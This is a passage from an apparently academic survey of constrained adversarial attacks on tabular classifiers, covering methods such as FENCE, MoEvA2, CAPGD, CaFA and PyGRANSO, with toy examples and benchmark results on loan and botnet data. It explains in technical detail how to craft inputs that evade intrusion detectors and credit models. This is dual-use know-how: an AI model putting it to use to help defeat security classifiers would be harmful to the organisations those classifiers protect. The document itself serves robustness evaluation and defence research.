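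The reviewers distinguish three kinds of rule. Some features, such as a date of birth, are fixed, so an attacker cannot change them. Most features have a type and a range, so an age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120. Some features are also related to each other, as when a formula ties a loan's instalment to its amount, rate and term. Of the 53 studies, 33 respect fixed features, 38 respect types or ranges, 28 respect relations, and only 13 respect all three.

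Fixed features shrink the search by removing unknowns. In the data of Simonetto and colleagues, 19 of the 47 loan features and 324 of the 756 botnet features are fixed. Ranges form a box, which FAB and other image attacks already handle. Types are harder to handle. A category with five possible values usually becomes five features, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and a gradient step leaves fractions in all of them. Most attacks round these features afterwards.

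Rules between features are the constraints g_j(x+δ) ≤ b_j of the minimum-norm problem. Nineteen studies enforce these rules explicitly, while thirteen rely on an implicit method, usually a generative model trained on real records in the hope that its outputs will follow the same rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99 percent of such outputs can break the rules, so the rest of this section covers explicit methods.

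### Recomputing the dependent features

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, divide related features into families. Each family has a representative feature, and the attack computes the other members from it. One iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective and pick the changeable feature with the largest component.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, take a gradient step on the family's representative and recompute the other members. If the result is farther from x than the permitted distance, halve the step and try again.
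3. If the feature is independent, step on it alone and pull the point back within the permitted distance.
4. Stop if the classifier now predicts the class the attacker wants.

FENCE has update formulas for several common relations: weighted sums with a fixed total, ratios that must stay within limits, averages that must lie between a minimum and a maximum, and quotients such as x_i = x_j/x_k. For the quotient, it changes x_j and then sets x_i to the new value of x_j/x_k. Users must still specify the families, representatives and updates for each application. In one of Chernikova and Oprea's tests, adding 12 network connections changed a prediction from "malicious" to "benign".

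FENCE's published algorithm steps along the slope of the objective in the representative feature alone, ignoring the effect of the features it then recomputes. Suppose that the score falls by 1 for each unit increase in x₁ and rises by 1 for each unit increase in x₂, and that x₂ must equal 2x₁. To lower the score, FENCE would raise x₁. But raising x₁ by one unit also raises x₂ by two, so the score rises by 1. The chain rule gives the correct slope, −1 + 2·1 = 1, so x₁ should fall.

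ConAML, a 2020 attack by Li and colleagues, applies a similar split to sensor readings from cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, it builds a matrix of dependencies, propagates gradients through the independent features and adjusts the dependent ones linearly. For linear equalities, the adjustment is easy to write down. If a valid perturbation must satisfy Aδ = 0, and A splits into a part A_I for the independent features and an invertible part A_D for the dependent ones, then

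δ_D = −A_D⁻¹ A_I δ_I.

Every choice of δ_I now gives a perturbation that satisfies the equalities, but a gradient step on δ_I does not give the shortest one. Suppose three meter readings satisfy x₃ = x₁ + x₂, and the classifier uses only x₁, which must rise by 1 to reach the decision boundary. Stepping along the gradient in x₁ and x₂ gives δ = (1, 0, 1), with length 1.41. The shortest valid change is (1, −½, ½), with length 1.22, which lowers x₂ so that x₃ rises less. An attack finds this change only if its distance measure includes the dependent features.

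Recomputation needs an order in which to compute the features, as do the substitutions that extend Carlini and Wagner's change of variables, and there may be no such order when many rules overlap. Moving a point back towards x can also break a rule. For example, if x_i = x_j/x_k holds at both x and the new point, it generally fails halfway between them.

### Translating rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues avoided hand-written updates by letting the user state the rules in a small language of arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". A fixed table translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation.

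| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is tiny |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of b₁, …, b_k | the smallest absolute difference between a and any b_i |
| A and B | the penalty for A plus the penalty for B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

The packet rule becomes the penalty max(0, bytes − 1500·packets). For a lender that offers 36-month and 60-month loans, the penalty is the distance from the term T to 36 or 60, whichever is nearer.

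If-then rules can also be expressed as penalties, though less neatly. The rule "if 'http' occurs, there must be a slash" means that the count of "http" is zero or the count of slashes is positive. For an address with three occurrences of "http" and no slash, the smaller of the two penalties is only τ, and raising the slash count by a ten-thousandth would remove it. A separate rule on types is needed to force the count up to one.

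C-PGD, the first attack that Simonetto and colleagues built on this table, modifies projected gradient descent so that it maximises

loss(x+δ) − Σ penalty_j(x+δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Its gradient includes only the convex penalties. After each step, a repair function resets features so that the remaining rules hold.

All the penalties in C-PGD have weight 1, so the result depends on how the rules are written. The running example has score f = 4 − x₁ − x₂, rule x₁·x₂ ≤ 2 and starting input (1, 1). With a loss of −f and a budget of ε = 3, the C-PGD objective has its maximum at a valid adversarial example with score −0.46. The rule 0.1·x₁x₂ ≤ 0.2 permits exactly the same inputs, but its penalty is ten times smaller, and the maximum moves to (3.12, 3.12), where the product x₁x₂ is 9.7. For the rule as first written, the weight has to exceed 0.29 to keep the maximum valid, and an attacker would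 not know this threshold beforehand.

### Evolutionary search

MoEvA2, the second attack in the same framework, uses no gradients. It maintains a population of candidates and tries to simultaneously minimise the probability that the classifier assigns to the original class, the distance from x, and the total penalty. The population starts as identical copies of x, because x already satisfies all the rules. Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from random inputs.

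In each generation, MoEvA2 creates new candidates by exchanging runs of features between existing ones, then altering some features at random within their ranges. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. MoEvA2 first keeps the candidates that no other dominates, then fills the remaining places with the next-best candidates, chosen to keep the population varied.

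Exchanging features between candidates keeps each feature within its range but can break the relations between features. If the two solutions of the running example, (3.41, 0.59) and (0.59, 3.41), exchange their first feature, the results are (0.59, 0.59) and (3.41, 3.41). The first keeps its original class, and the second has a product of 11.7. The search therefore relies on selection to discard the many candidates that break rules.

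Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on neural networks, using 4,000 loans with ε = 0.2 and 389 botnet records with ε = 4. They rescaled all features to between 0 and 1 and measured distance in the l2 norm. For comparison, they ran plain projected gradient descent (PGD), then used a mathematical programming solver to look for a valid point near the result. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each attack found a valid point, a misclassified point, and a point that was both.

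| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: misclassified | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: misclassified | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The solver either found no valid point within the budget or found one that the network classified correctly. C-PGD had some success on the loan data but none on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet failure to that dataset's 360 rules, whose penalty gradients can point in opposite directions. Raising the number of iterations from 500 to 2,000 increased C-PGD's success rate on the loan data only from 8.88 to 10.75 percent and left it at zero on the botnet data.

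MoEvA2 needed a long search to succeed. On the botnet data, it succeeded for 12.92 percent of records after 100 generations, 99.48 percent after 500 and all of them after 1,000. Because it needs no gradient, it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Its success rates against random forests were lower, from 5.41 percent on the botnet data to 41.51 percent on the loan data.

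The same researchers also added rules as a defence. They created new features that record whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and retrained the networks with them. An attacker who moves a feature across its average must then keep the new feature consistent. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48 to 80.43 percent on the loans and from 100 percent to zero on the botnet data. But each new feature is a function of existing ones, so an attacker could recompute it after every change, as FENCE does with dependent features. The botnet result may therefore be due more to MoEvA2's search than to the records' distance from the decision boundary.

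### CAPGD and CAA

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD did poorly because of the way it searched. It shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not they were working, and always started from the original input. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving.
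- Each move includes part of the previous one, which carries the search through small irregularities.
- After every step, CAPGD takes each rule that sets a feature equal to a formula and recomputes that feature.
- The attack runs twice, from the original input and from a random point within the budget.

Without the random start, a search from (1, 1) in the running example would stay on the diagonal, as with DDN and FMN.

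CAA, the combined attack, runs CAPGD first, then runs the slower MoEvA2 only on the inputs where CAPGD fails. The 2024 tests used an l2 budget of 0.5 on four datasets and five neural network architectures. The table shows the range of robust accuracy across the architectures. An invalid result counts as a failed attack, so lower accuracy means more valid adversarial examples. The hospital data cover the survival of intensive care patients.

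| Dataset | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 92.5–94.4 | 88.5–93.3 | 10.9–72.6 | 17.5–58.2 | 8.9–58.0 |
| Loans | 66.4–69.5 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.2–55.5 | 0.8–55.4 | 0.0–53.6 |
| Hospital patients | 72.3–79.7 | 71.5–77.5 | 10.2–65.1 | 13.9–68.8 | 5.3–63.8 |
| Botnet | 95.1–97.8 | 95.1–97.8 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 | 0.0–95.3 |

CAPGD succeeded on all 132 inputs where the older gradient attacks had succeeded, and on 6,597 others where they had failed. In a comparison of CAPGD, MoEvA2 and a graph-based attack, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 inputs and MoEvA2 alone on 953, so the two complemented each other. For one architecture on the loan data, CAA took 10 seconds and MoEvA2 took 50.

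The botnet row shows how much robust accuracy can depend on the length of the search. With 1,000 generations instead of 100, robust accuracy fell to zero for two of the five architectures, one of which had been at 94.0 percent. Two others stayed near 95 percent. They may be robust, or the search may still have been too short.

Gradients may still be useful under many rules, even though CAPGD failed completely on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues describe the 360 rules for this data as linear. Except for features that must be whole numbers, a quadratic program could therefore move the result of each gradient step to the exact nearest valid point. Penalties and recomputing single features cannot do this.

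CAA has since been used to test newer models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) applies it to TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two networks trained on synthetic tables that classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples. On the loan data, TabPFNv2 and TabICL had robust accuracies of 8.5 and 10.2 percent respectively, compared with 52.6 percent for the most robust specialised network.

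### Mining the rules from data

All these attacks need a list of rules, which usually comes from an expert. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts the rules automatically from a dataset. The rules are denial constraints, a concept from database research, and each one lists comparisons between two records that can never all hold at once. For example, a constraint could rule out two loans with the same rate and term where the larger loan has the smaller instalment. The algorithm that extracts them tolerates a few exceptions, since real data contain errors.

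CaFA then attacks in two stages. First, TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tabular data, searches for a misclassified point while respecting feature types and ranges. It tries to change few features, and to change each only a little relative to its usual spread. Second, a SAT solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of logical conditions, moves the point to satisfy the mined constraints.

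The second stage resembles combining PGD with a solver, which had failed completely in 2021. Ben-Tov and colleagues say it works better here because TabPGD's results break fewer relations, leaving the solver less to change, and because the projection uses heuristics that try to preserve the misclassification. They also tested TabPGD with an older kind of mined logical rule, under which earlier researchers had reached a success rate of at most 60 percent. TabPGD reached 87.6 percent, so a weak attack explains much of the earlier result.

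Mined constraints of this kind compare values but contain no arithmetic, so the loan constraint above catches an instalment that is too low compared with a similar loan in the data but allows small departures from the instalment formula. The smallest valid perturbation looks shorter than it is when the rules are too loose, and longer when they are too strict. Djilani and colleagues did not use CaFA because its mining algorithm could not handle the number of constraints in their datasets.

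### Success within a budget again

C-PGD, CAPGD, CAA and CaFA all solve the fixed-budget form, as does FENCE with one of its two objectives. FENCE's other objective adds the norm to a Carlini-Wagner loss, but the algorithm still stops at the first misclassified point and does not then shorten the perturbation. MoEvA2 minimises distance as one of its three aims, but Simonetto and colleagues reported only whether it succeeded within ε. Later work has also used fixed budgets. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) ran CaFA within an l∞ budget to compare kernel machines, an older family of classifiers, with neural networks.

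A success at ε = 0.5 proves only that the smallest valid perturbation is no longer than 0.5, and it may be much shorter. A failure gives no bound, because the attack can miss valid examples that exist. In the 2021 loan results, C-PGD failed on about 90 percent of the loans at ε = 0.2, and its success rate had already stopped rising at ε = 0.1. But MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples within the same 0.2 for 97 percent of the loans, so C-PGD missed valid examples for at least about 87 percent of them.

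### When projection undoes the step

A more direct way to find the smallest perturbation is to take a minimum-norm image attack and add a projection onto the valid inputs. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Alhussien and colleagues did this in 2024 to attack intrusion detectors, using both DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The running example shows how this can fail. From (1, 1), DeepFool steps to (2, 2), and the projection moves that point to (√2, √2), where the classification is correct again. If the attack projects only once, it returns this point and fails. If it continues, DeepFool adds 0.586 to each feature, which leads back to (2, 2), and the two steps repeat forever, although the valid adversarial examples (3.41, 0.59) and (0.59, 3.41) exist.

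In this case the cycle depends on perfect symmetry. DeepFool's step leaves the difference between the two features unchanged, and near the diagonal the projection multiplies that difference by 1/(2 − √2), or about 1.7. From an input such as (1.1, 1), the iteration moves away from the diagonal and converges to the right answer, (3.41, 0.59). Each projected point still has a slightly positive score, so the iteration reaches that answer only in the limit, and the attack also needs a small overshoot.

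Other cycles persist despite any small disturbance. Suppose a lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans, the applicant can change only the term, and the decision flips at 45 months. From 36 months, DeepFool steps to 45, and the search then returns to 36, the nearest permitted term. Starting from 37 or adding a little noise does not help, because every term below 48 is closer to 36 than to 60. The search therefore never finds the valid adversarial example at 60 months.

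Neither kind of cycle can occur if both sets are closed and convex and have a point in common. Let C be one of the sets, P(x) the point of C closest to x, and z any point in both sets. Convexity implies

‖P(x) − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − P(x)‖².

Each projection therefore brings the search closer to z, and a long move brings it much closer. Since the distance to z cannot fall below zero, the moves must shrink towards zero, and the search converges to a point that lies in both sets. This is the classical method of alternating projections.

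If the cap x₂ ≤ 1.5 replaces the product rule, both sets in the example are convex. The search goes from (2, 2) to (2, 1.5), (2.25, 1.75), (2.25, 1.5) and (2.375, 1.625), and converges to (2.5, 1.5), which gives the smallest valid perturbation. With several rules or curved ones, the limit is still valid but may not be the closest valid point.

The product rule and the two loan terms define non-convex sets, so the inequality can fail. From (2, 2), the projection onto x₁·x₂ ≤ 2 increases the distance to both solutions from 2 to 2.16. For such sets, alternating projections can stall at any strict local minimum of the distance between the valid inputs and the misclassified ones, even if the two sets intersect elsewhere.

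### A learned projection

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, replace the exact projection with a learned one. Their method, CARDIFF, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. CARDIFF alternates several steps of projected gradient descent with several denoising steps. After each denoising step, it moves the point in the direction that most quickly reduces the sum of the squared violations of six loan rules. The length of this correction depends mainly on how well its direction aligns with the model's estimate of a clean record.

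| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.84 |

CARDIFF reduced the violation to about an eighth of C-PGD's and caused more errors than either PGD or C-PGD. But its violation is not zero, and the table does not show how many of its adversarial examples are valid. The robust accuracies here probably count invalid examples as successes. Plain PGD found no valid examples for the loans in 2021, so under the stricter rule of the CAA tests its robust accuracy would be close to the accuracy without an attack. The figure for CAPGD is also odd, because that attack recomputes dependent features after every step. It may be due to a single rule measured in large units, which can make a sum of squares large.

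Dogoulis and colleagues do not prove convergence and say that their method works best when it starts near realistic data. The method also requires a smooth measure of constraint violation, which excludes many if-then rules. A learned projection need not return the nearest valid point, so it might break the cycle in the running example, but it is not guaranteed to.

### Repairing the result afterwards

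Repairing a finished attack can undo much of its success, even when there are no relations between features. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested this on a network traffic classifier made of decision trees. It used two numerical and two categorical features and labelled 99.3 percent of 1,000 test records correctly. Two of the attacks, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, need only the predicted class. They start from a misclassified input and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified, so they aim for a small distance and have no fixed budget.

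Silva and colleagues ran each attack with and without a final repair, which rounds values that must be whole numbers and keeps only the largest entry of each category. The table shows the percentage of records whose predicted class changed when the attack could aim for any wrong class.

| Attack | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| BoundaryAttack | 68.8 | 9.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8 | 42.9 |

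The unrepaired results were not valid network records. HopSkipJump set some category entries, which can only be 0 or 1, to values as high as 247,739. A third attack, A2PM, changes numbers only within observed intervals and changes categories only to combinations that occur in real data. It changed the predicted class of 89.2 percent of the records in under a second, while each of the other two attacks took more than three minutes. For future work, Silva and colleagues propose enforcing validity at every step and adding rules that relate features to one another.

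## General-purpose constrained solvers, 2021 to 2023

The attacks described so far either change the classifier's decision first and then clip, project or repair the result, or add a penalty for breaking the rules. A general-purpose constrained solver instead takes an objective and a list of constraints, and treats misclassification as one more constraint alongside the rules. Such solvers are much older than adversarial attacks, and from 2021 researchers adapted one of them to neural networks.

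### One quadratic program per step

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) replaces the original problem with a series of quadratic programs. According to Gill, Murray and Saunders (2005), in *SNOPT*, Wilson first suggested it for convex problems, and Biggs, Han and Powell popularised it for general nonlinear constraints. From the current perturbation δ, the method looks for a step d that solves

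minimise δ·d + ½ d·Hd over all d, subject to

g_j(x+δ) + ∇g_j(x+δ)·d ≤ b_j for every j, and y·(f(x+δ) + ∇f(x+δ)·d) ≤ c.

The solver linearises every constraint at the current point, and the matrix H accounts for the curvature that this discards. Ideally, H is the identity matrix, which is the Hessian of ½‖δ‖², plus the sum of the constraints' Hessians, each multiplied by that constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

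If H is the identity, the objective equals ½‖δ+d‖² up to a constant. The step then leads to the point closest to the original input that satisfies all the linearised constraints. Without feature constraints, this is the HL-RF step. DeepFool instead minimises ½‖d‖² subject only to the linearised classification constraint. Its objective omits δ·d, the only term that involves the original input.

The curvature in H removes the instability of HL-RF near a solution. On the parabola 1 − u₂ + u₁² = 0 with the input at the origin, a full HL-RF step from (0.1, 1) changes the error in u₁ from 0.1 to −0.190. With the multiplier at its correct value of 1, H has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and the SQP step from the same point reduces the error to 0.0007. The NEOS Guide's *Sequential Quadratic Programming* describes SQP as a generalisation of Newton's method, and SQP shares that method's fast local convergence.

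### Linearised constraints that contradict each other

In the two-feature example, the quadratic program has no solution at the original input. The score there is 2, so the linearised classification constraint is d₁ + d₂ ≥ 2. The product x₁·x₂ is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the linearised rule is d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. No step satisfies both, although valid adversarial examples exist. The exact rule is d₁ + d₂ + d₁d₂ ≤ 1, and linearisation drops the d₁d₂ term. The true solutions satisfy the exact rule by raising one feature and lowering the other, which makes this term negative.

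An elastic version of SQP lets the step violate the linearised constraints and charges for the violation. SNOPT, the solver that Gill and colleagues describe, switches to this mode when a quadratic program has no solution or when its multipliers grow large. With H as the identity, the elastic step minimises

½‖δ+d‖² + ρ·(total violation of the linearised constraints).

The penalty parameter ρ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier at the solution, which is 3 in the example, so we use ρ = 5. From (1, 1), every step with d₁ + d₂ between 1 and 2 has a total violation of exactly 1, and the elastic method takes the shortest one, to (1.5, 1.5). The next step leads to (1.417, 1.417), and the search converges to (√2, √2). At that point the classifier is still correct and, to first order, no small move reduces the total violation.

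A start slightly off the diagonal avoids this. From (1.1, 1), with distances still measured from (1, 1), the linearised constraints can both be satisfied, but the closest point that does so is (13, −9). The elastic method allows some violation of the linearised constraints to avoid moving that far. It moves to (1.70, 1.27), (2.15, 0.84), (3.66, 0.34), (3.43, 0.57) and (3.414, 0.586), which agrees with the correct corner to three decimal places. Each of these full steps lowers the sum of ½‖δ‖² and ρ times the actual violation.

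SNOPT relaxes only nonlinear constraints. It first finds a point that satisfies all the linear ones and then keeps them satisfied. For traffic records this would enforce the packet rule at every step. In the example the score is linear, so SNOPT would never relax the classification constraint. If it began at (2, 2), the nearest point on the boundary, it would be stuck, because the product is at its maximum along the boundary there and its slope in that direction is zero.

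### BFGS-SQP and its steering rule

Curtis, Mitchell and Overton (2016), in *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization*, built an elastic SQP method for functions with kinks. It needs gradients almost everywhere but no second derivatives. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates H from the way the gradient changes between successive points. The method tries to lower the penalty function

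½‖δ‖² + ρ·v(δ),

where v(δ) is the sum of the amounts by which the constraints are violated. One iteration works as follows:

1. Solve the elastic quadratic program with the current ρ.
2. If the step promises too little reduction in violation, compute a reference step that ignores the objective. Raise ρ until the step promises at least a set fraction of the reference step's reduction.
3. Search along the step for a point where the penalty function has fallen enough and its slope has flattened enough. If the search finds none, end the run.
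4. Stop if the violation and a measure of stationarity are both below their tolerances. Otherwise update H and repeat.

Curtis and colleagues put the weight on the objective and lower that weight, which has the same effect as raising ρ. They call the second stage steering. In the example with ρ = 2, the penalty function has a local minimum at (2, 1), which satisfies the rule but has a score of 1, so the classifier is still right. A method that kept ρ at 2 would stop there. But the reference step from (2, 1) leads to (4, 0), where both linearised constraints hold, so steering raises ρ. With H as the identity, doubling ρ to 4 already gives a step predicted to remove 40 percent of the violation.

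BFGS-SQP needs a stopping rule that works for functions with kinks, such as |z|. The slope of |z| is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so it does not shrink as the search approaches the minimum. BFGS-SQP therefore keeps the gradients from recent nearby points and stops when some weighted combination of them is close to zero. For |z|, equal weights on −1 and +1 give zero. With constraints, the combination also includes the constraints' gradients, so the rule is a version of the KKT test for functions with kinks.

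Curtis and colleagues state that the method has no convergence guarantees. An earlier method, from Curtis and Overton's *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization* (2009), provably converges to stationary points with probability one. It samples gradients at random points around the current one, and the number of gradients per iteration grows in proportion to the number of variables. It needs thousands for a small colour image with 3,072 values but only dozens for a loan with 47 features, so it may be practical for tabular data.

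Gradient sampling's guarantee did not give it better results in Curtis and colleagues' tests on designing controllers for dynamical systems. On one problem with 46 variables, BFGS-SQP lowered the objective more than gradient sampling, which took over ten times as long per iteration. A method that raised ρ on a fixed schedule took more than 100 iterations to make real progress towards validity. SNOPT, which assumes smooth functions, kept every point valid but lowered the objective least.

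### Why Ipopt and Knitro fit networks poorly

Ipopt and Knitro are widely used interior-point solvers for smooth constrained problems, which means they approach inequality constraints from the inside. Liang and colleagues give two reasons why such solvers are unreliable for attacks on networks. First, the solvers are designed for continuously differentiable functions, but the gradient of a network with rectified linear units jumps at kinks. Second, most of them rely on the user to supply gradients, which nobody can derive by hand for a large network. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients from the program itself, solves the second problem but not the first.

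Gill and colleagues wrote in 2005 that Ipopt and Knitro required second derivatives. The second derivatives of a network of rectified linear units are zero wherever they exist, so they would give the solver no information about how the decision boundary bends.

The number of constraints also makes images difficult. Keeping 3,072 values between 0 and 1 takes 6,144 bounds, and Liang and colleagues say that typical problems become much harder as constraints multiply. This matters less for tabular data. The loan data have 104 conditions, and SNOPT was tested on problems with up to 40,000 constraints. If the classifier is a network with smooth activation functions and the rules are differentiable, the problem meets the standard solvers' assumptions. Liang and colleagues did not run Ipopt or Knitro, so their experiments do not show how much the kinks matter in practice.

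### PyGRANSO and constraint folding

*NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2021) introduced PyGRANSO, a version of BFGS-SQP for the machine-learning library PyTorch. The user writes code only for the objective and the constraints. PyGRANSO computes all gradients automatically and can run on graphics processors.

Used directly on images, PyGRANSO was slow and often gave poor solutions. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, therefore folded many constraints into one. For constraints written as c_i ≤ 0, the folded constraint is

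√( Σ max(c_i, 0)² ) ≤ 0.

The left side of the folded constraint is zero exactly when every original constraint holds, so folding does not change which inputs are valid. An equality h = 0 contributes h² to the sum. Folding makes the quadratic program at each step much smaller. It also adds kinks, but PyGRANSO can handle them. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image with an l∞ budget, only the folded version finished within 600 seconds.

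Folding discards information that matters more for rules between features than for pixel bounds. A constraint that currently holds contributes neither a value nor a slope, so it has no effect on the quadratic program. If the product rule in the example is folded, the linearised constraints at (1, 1) no longer contradict each other, but only because the program no longer includes the rule. The proposed step leads to (2, 2), where the product is 4. With ρ = 5, the line search rejects that point and halves the step, giving (1.5, 1.5), the same point as before.

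Folding constraints into one can produce a worse step even when the rules are linear. Suppose the rules are x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the search is at (1, 1). With separate constraints, the shortest step that satisfies both linearised rules leads to (0, 0), which is valid. The shortest step for the folded constraint leads to (−0.15, 0.23), which still breaks the second rule. Folding also combines violations measured in different units, so an error of one dollar in an instalment counts as much as an excess of one byte. The user can fold constraints in groups or rescale them first, but has to choose the groups and the scales.

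Liang and colleagues added two more techniques for the minimum-norm form, one of which is to rescale the objective. In the l∞ norm, a typical smallest perturbation is about 0.01, while the folded constraint combines thousands of pixel violations. Steering can only reduce the objective's influence, so the solver removes the violation and then hardly shortens the perturbation. On one CIFAR-10 image, the line search failed near iteration 25 and left a much larger perturbation than necessary. Multiplying the objective by √3072, or about 55, fixed this on that image.

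The other technique is a two-stage restart. The solver first runs for a short time from each of ten random starting points. It picks the run with the shortest valid perturbation, or the one with the smallest violation if none is valid, then starts again from that run's starting point and continues until it meets the stopping rule or an iteration limit. Choosing after a short run saves time but can discard a starting point that would have led to a shorter perturbation.

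### Minimum-norm results on images

Liang and colleagues compared PyGRANSO with FAB on networks trained to resist attacks. They used 88 images from CIFAR-10 and either 85 or 88 (the captions disagree) from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For the timing runs, both tolerances were 0.01, and the iteration limits were 4,000 and 5,000. The table gives mean distances and the standard deviation of the per-image difference between the two solvers.

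| Dataset | Norm | FAB | PyGRANSO | Standard deviation of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100 | l1 | 435.4 | 408.1 | 70.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | l2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-100 | l∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

The advantage is clear in l1, at more than three standard errors on both datasets, but not in l2. The mean l2 difference on CIFAR-10 is 0.019 in PyGRANSO's favour, with a standard error of about 0.027, so the two solvers are indistinguishable on average. The standard deviation of 0.25 means they differed considerably on at least some images, so pooling their results would help.

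PyGRANSO was also faster on average than FAB run with its usual five restarts of 100 iterations, except in l∞ on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-budget form, PyGRANSO was about ten times slower than an adaptive version of projected gradient descent. PyGRANSO can reach the iteration limit without meeting the tolerances. Liang and colleagues plot when each run stopped but do not state what share reached the limit.

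The main reason to use a general solver is that it accepts distances for which FAB has no projection formula. Liang and colleagues found perturbations in the l1.5 and l8 norms for 60 CIFAR-10 images. For every image, the distances satisfied l1.5 ≥ l2 ≥ l8, as true minima must. This is a weak check because a solver could be wrong by a large factor and still get the order right. For example, if a perturbation changes all 3,072 values equally, its l1.5 norm is 3.8 times its l2 norm.

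A stronger check used the fixed-budget form, with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times the distance found by the minimum-norm search. If those distances were exact, no adversarial example would exist within the smaller budget, and one would always exist within the larger. At 0.8 times the distance, the attack succeeded on one of 60 images in l1.5 (98.33 percent robust accuracy) and four of 60 in l8 (93.33 percent), so the minimum-norm distances for those images were at least 25 percent too long. At 1.2 times the distance, the fixed-budget search failed on 13 percent of the images in l1.5, although the minimum-norm search had already found adversarial examples within that budget.

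The perceptual distance comes closest to a nonlinear feature constraint. It compares two images through the internal activations of a trained network, so limiting it to 0.5 imposes a constraint g(x+δ) ≤ b in which g is a network. PyGRANSO, using the difference between logits as its loss, found a valid adversarial example for each of the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100. The best of three attacks designed for this distance succeeded on 97.0 percent of the images, and another returned points that broke the limit on 41.6 percent.

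However, this was an easy test of constraint handling. The distance limit of 0.5 was loose, since PyGRANSO found distances far below it on all 85 images tried in the minimum-norm form, and it was the only constraint apart from the pixel bounds. All these experiments change the distance measure and keep the pixel bounds, and none imposes rules between features. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) proposes PyGRANSO for problems with equations between variables, such as the balance of forces in a bridge design, but gives formulations without measured results.

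### What a stationarity report certifies

When PyGRANSO stops normally, it reports a small total violation and a small stationarity measure, which together mean that the point nearly satisfies the KKT conditions. FAB and the other attacks that stop after a fixed number of iterations give no such information. Liang and colleagues found that the best iteration for FAB varied widely between images and often came after the default limit. If PyGRANSO reaches its limit or its line search fails, the user can see from the two values that the result is unfinished.

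A KKT point need not be the smallest perturbation, as with the farther corner for the input (1.2, 1). The violation must also be checked together with the stationarity measure. The point (√2, √2) is stationary, but its violation is 1.17, so PyGRANSO would not report success.

The tolerances can also hide errors. A violation of up to 0.01 may be in the classification constraint, in which case the classifier is still right and the perturbation is not adversarial. In the example from (1, 1), this would understate the distance by only about 0.012. A margin |c| larger than the tolerance prevents this error. Whether 0.01 is acceptable for rules such as the instalment formula depends on the units and on how exactly the lender checks the formula.

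A large ρ can also make the stationarity measure misleading. BFGS-SQP weights the objective by 1/ρ, so the perturbation's length contributes less to the measure as ρ grows. In the example, the point (4, 0.25) is valid and misclassified, with no active constraint, and lies 3.09 from the input, compared with 2.45 for the true minimum. If steering has raised ρ to 1,000 and H is still the initial identity matrix, the measure at this point is 3.09/1000, or about 0.003. This is below the tolerance of 0.01, so the solver would stop and report success, even though a small step straight towards the input would shorten the perturbation.

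## Augmented Lagrangian methods, 2020 to 2025

Augmented Lagrangian methods avoid the quadratic program that BFGS-SQP solves at every step. Like the penalty attacks of 2013 to 2016, they need only gradients, but they give each constraint its own multiplier and adjust it during the search. They were first used for image attacks in 2020 and for feature constraints in 2025.

### Why a squared penalty falls short

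The simplest way to enforce constraints with gradients alone is to charge for the square of each violation. In the two-feature example, with input (1, 1), score f = 4 − x₁ − x₂ and rule x₁·x₂ ≤ 2, the function to minimise is

½‖δ‖² + ½ρ·max(x₁x₂ − 2, 0)² + ½ρ·max(f, 0)².

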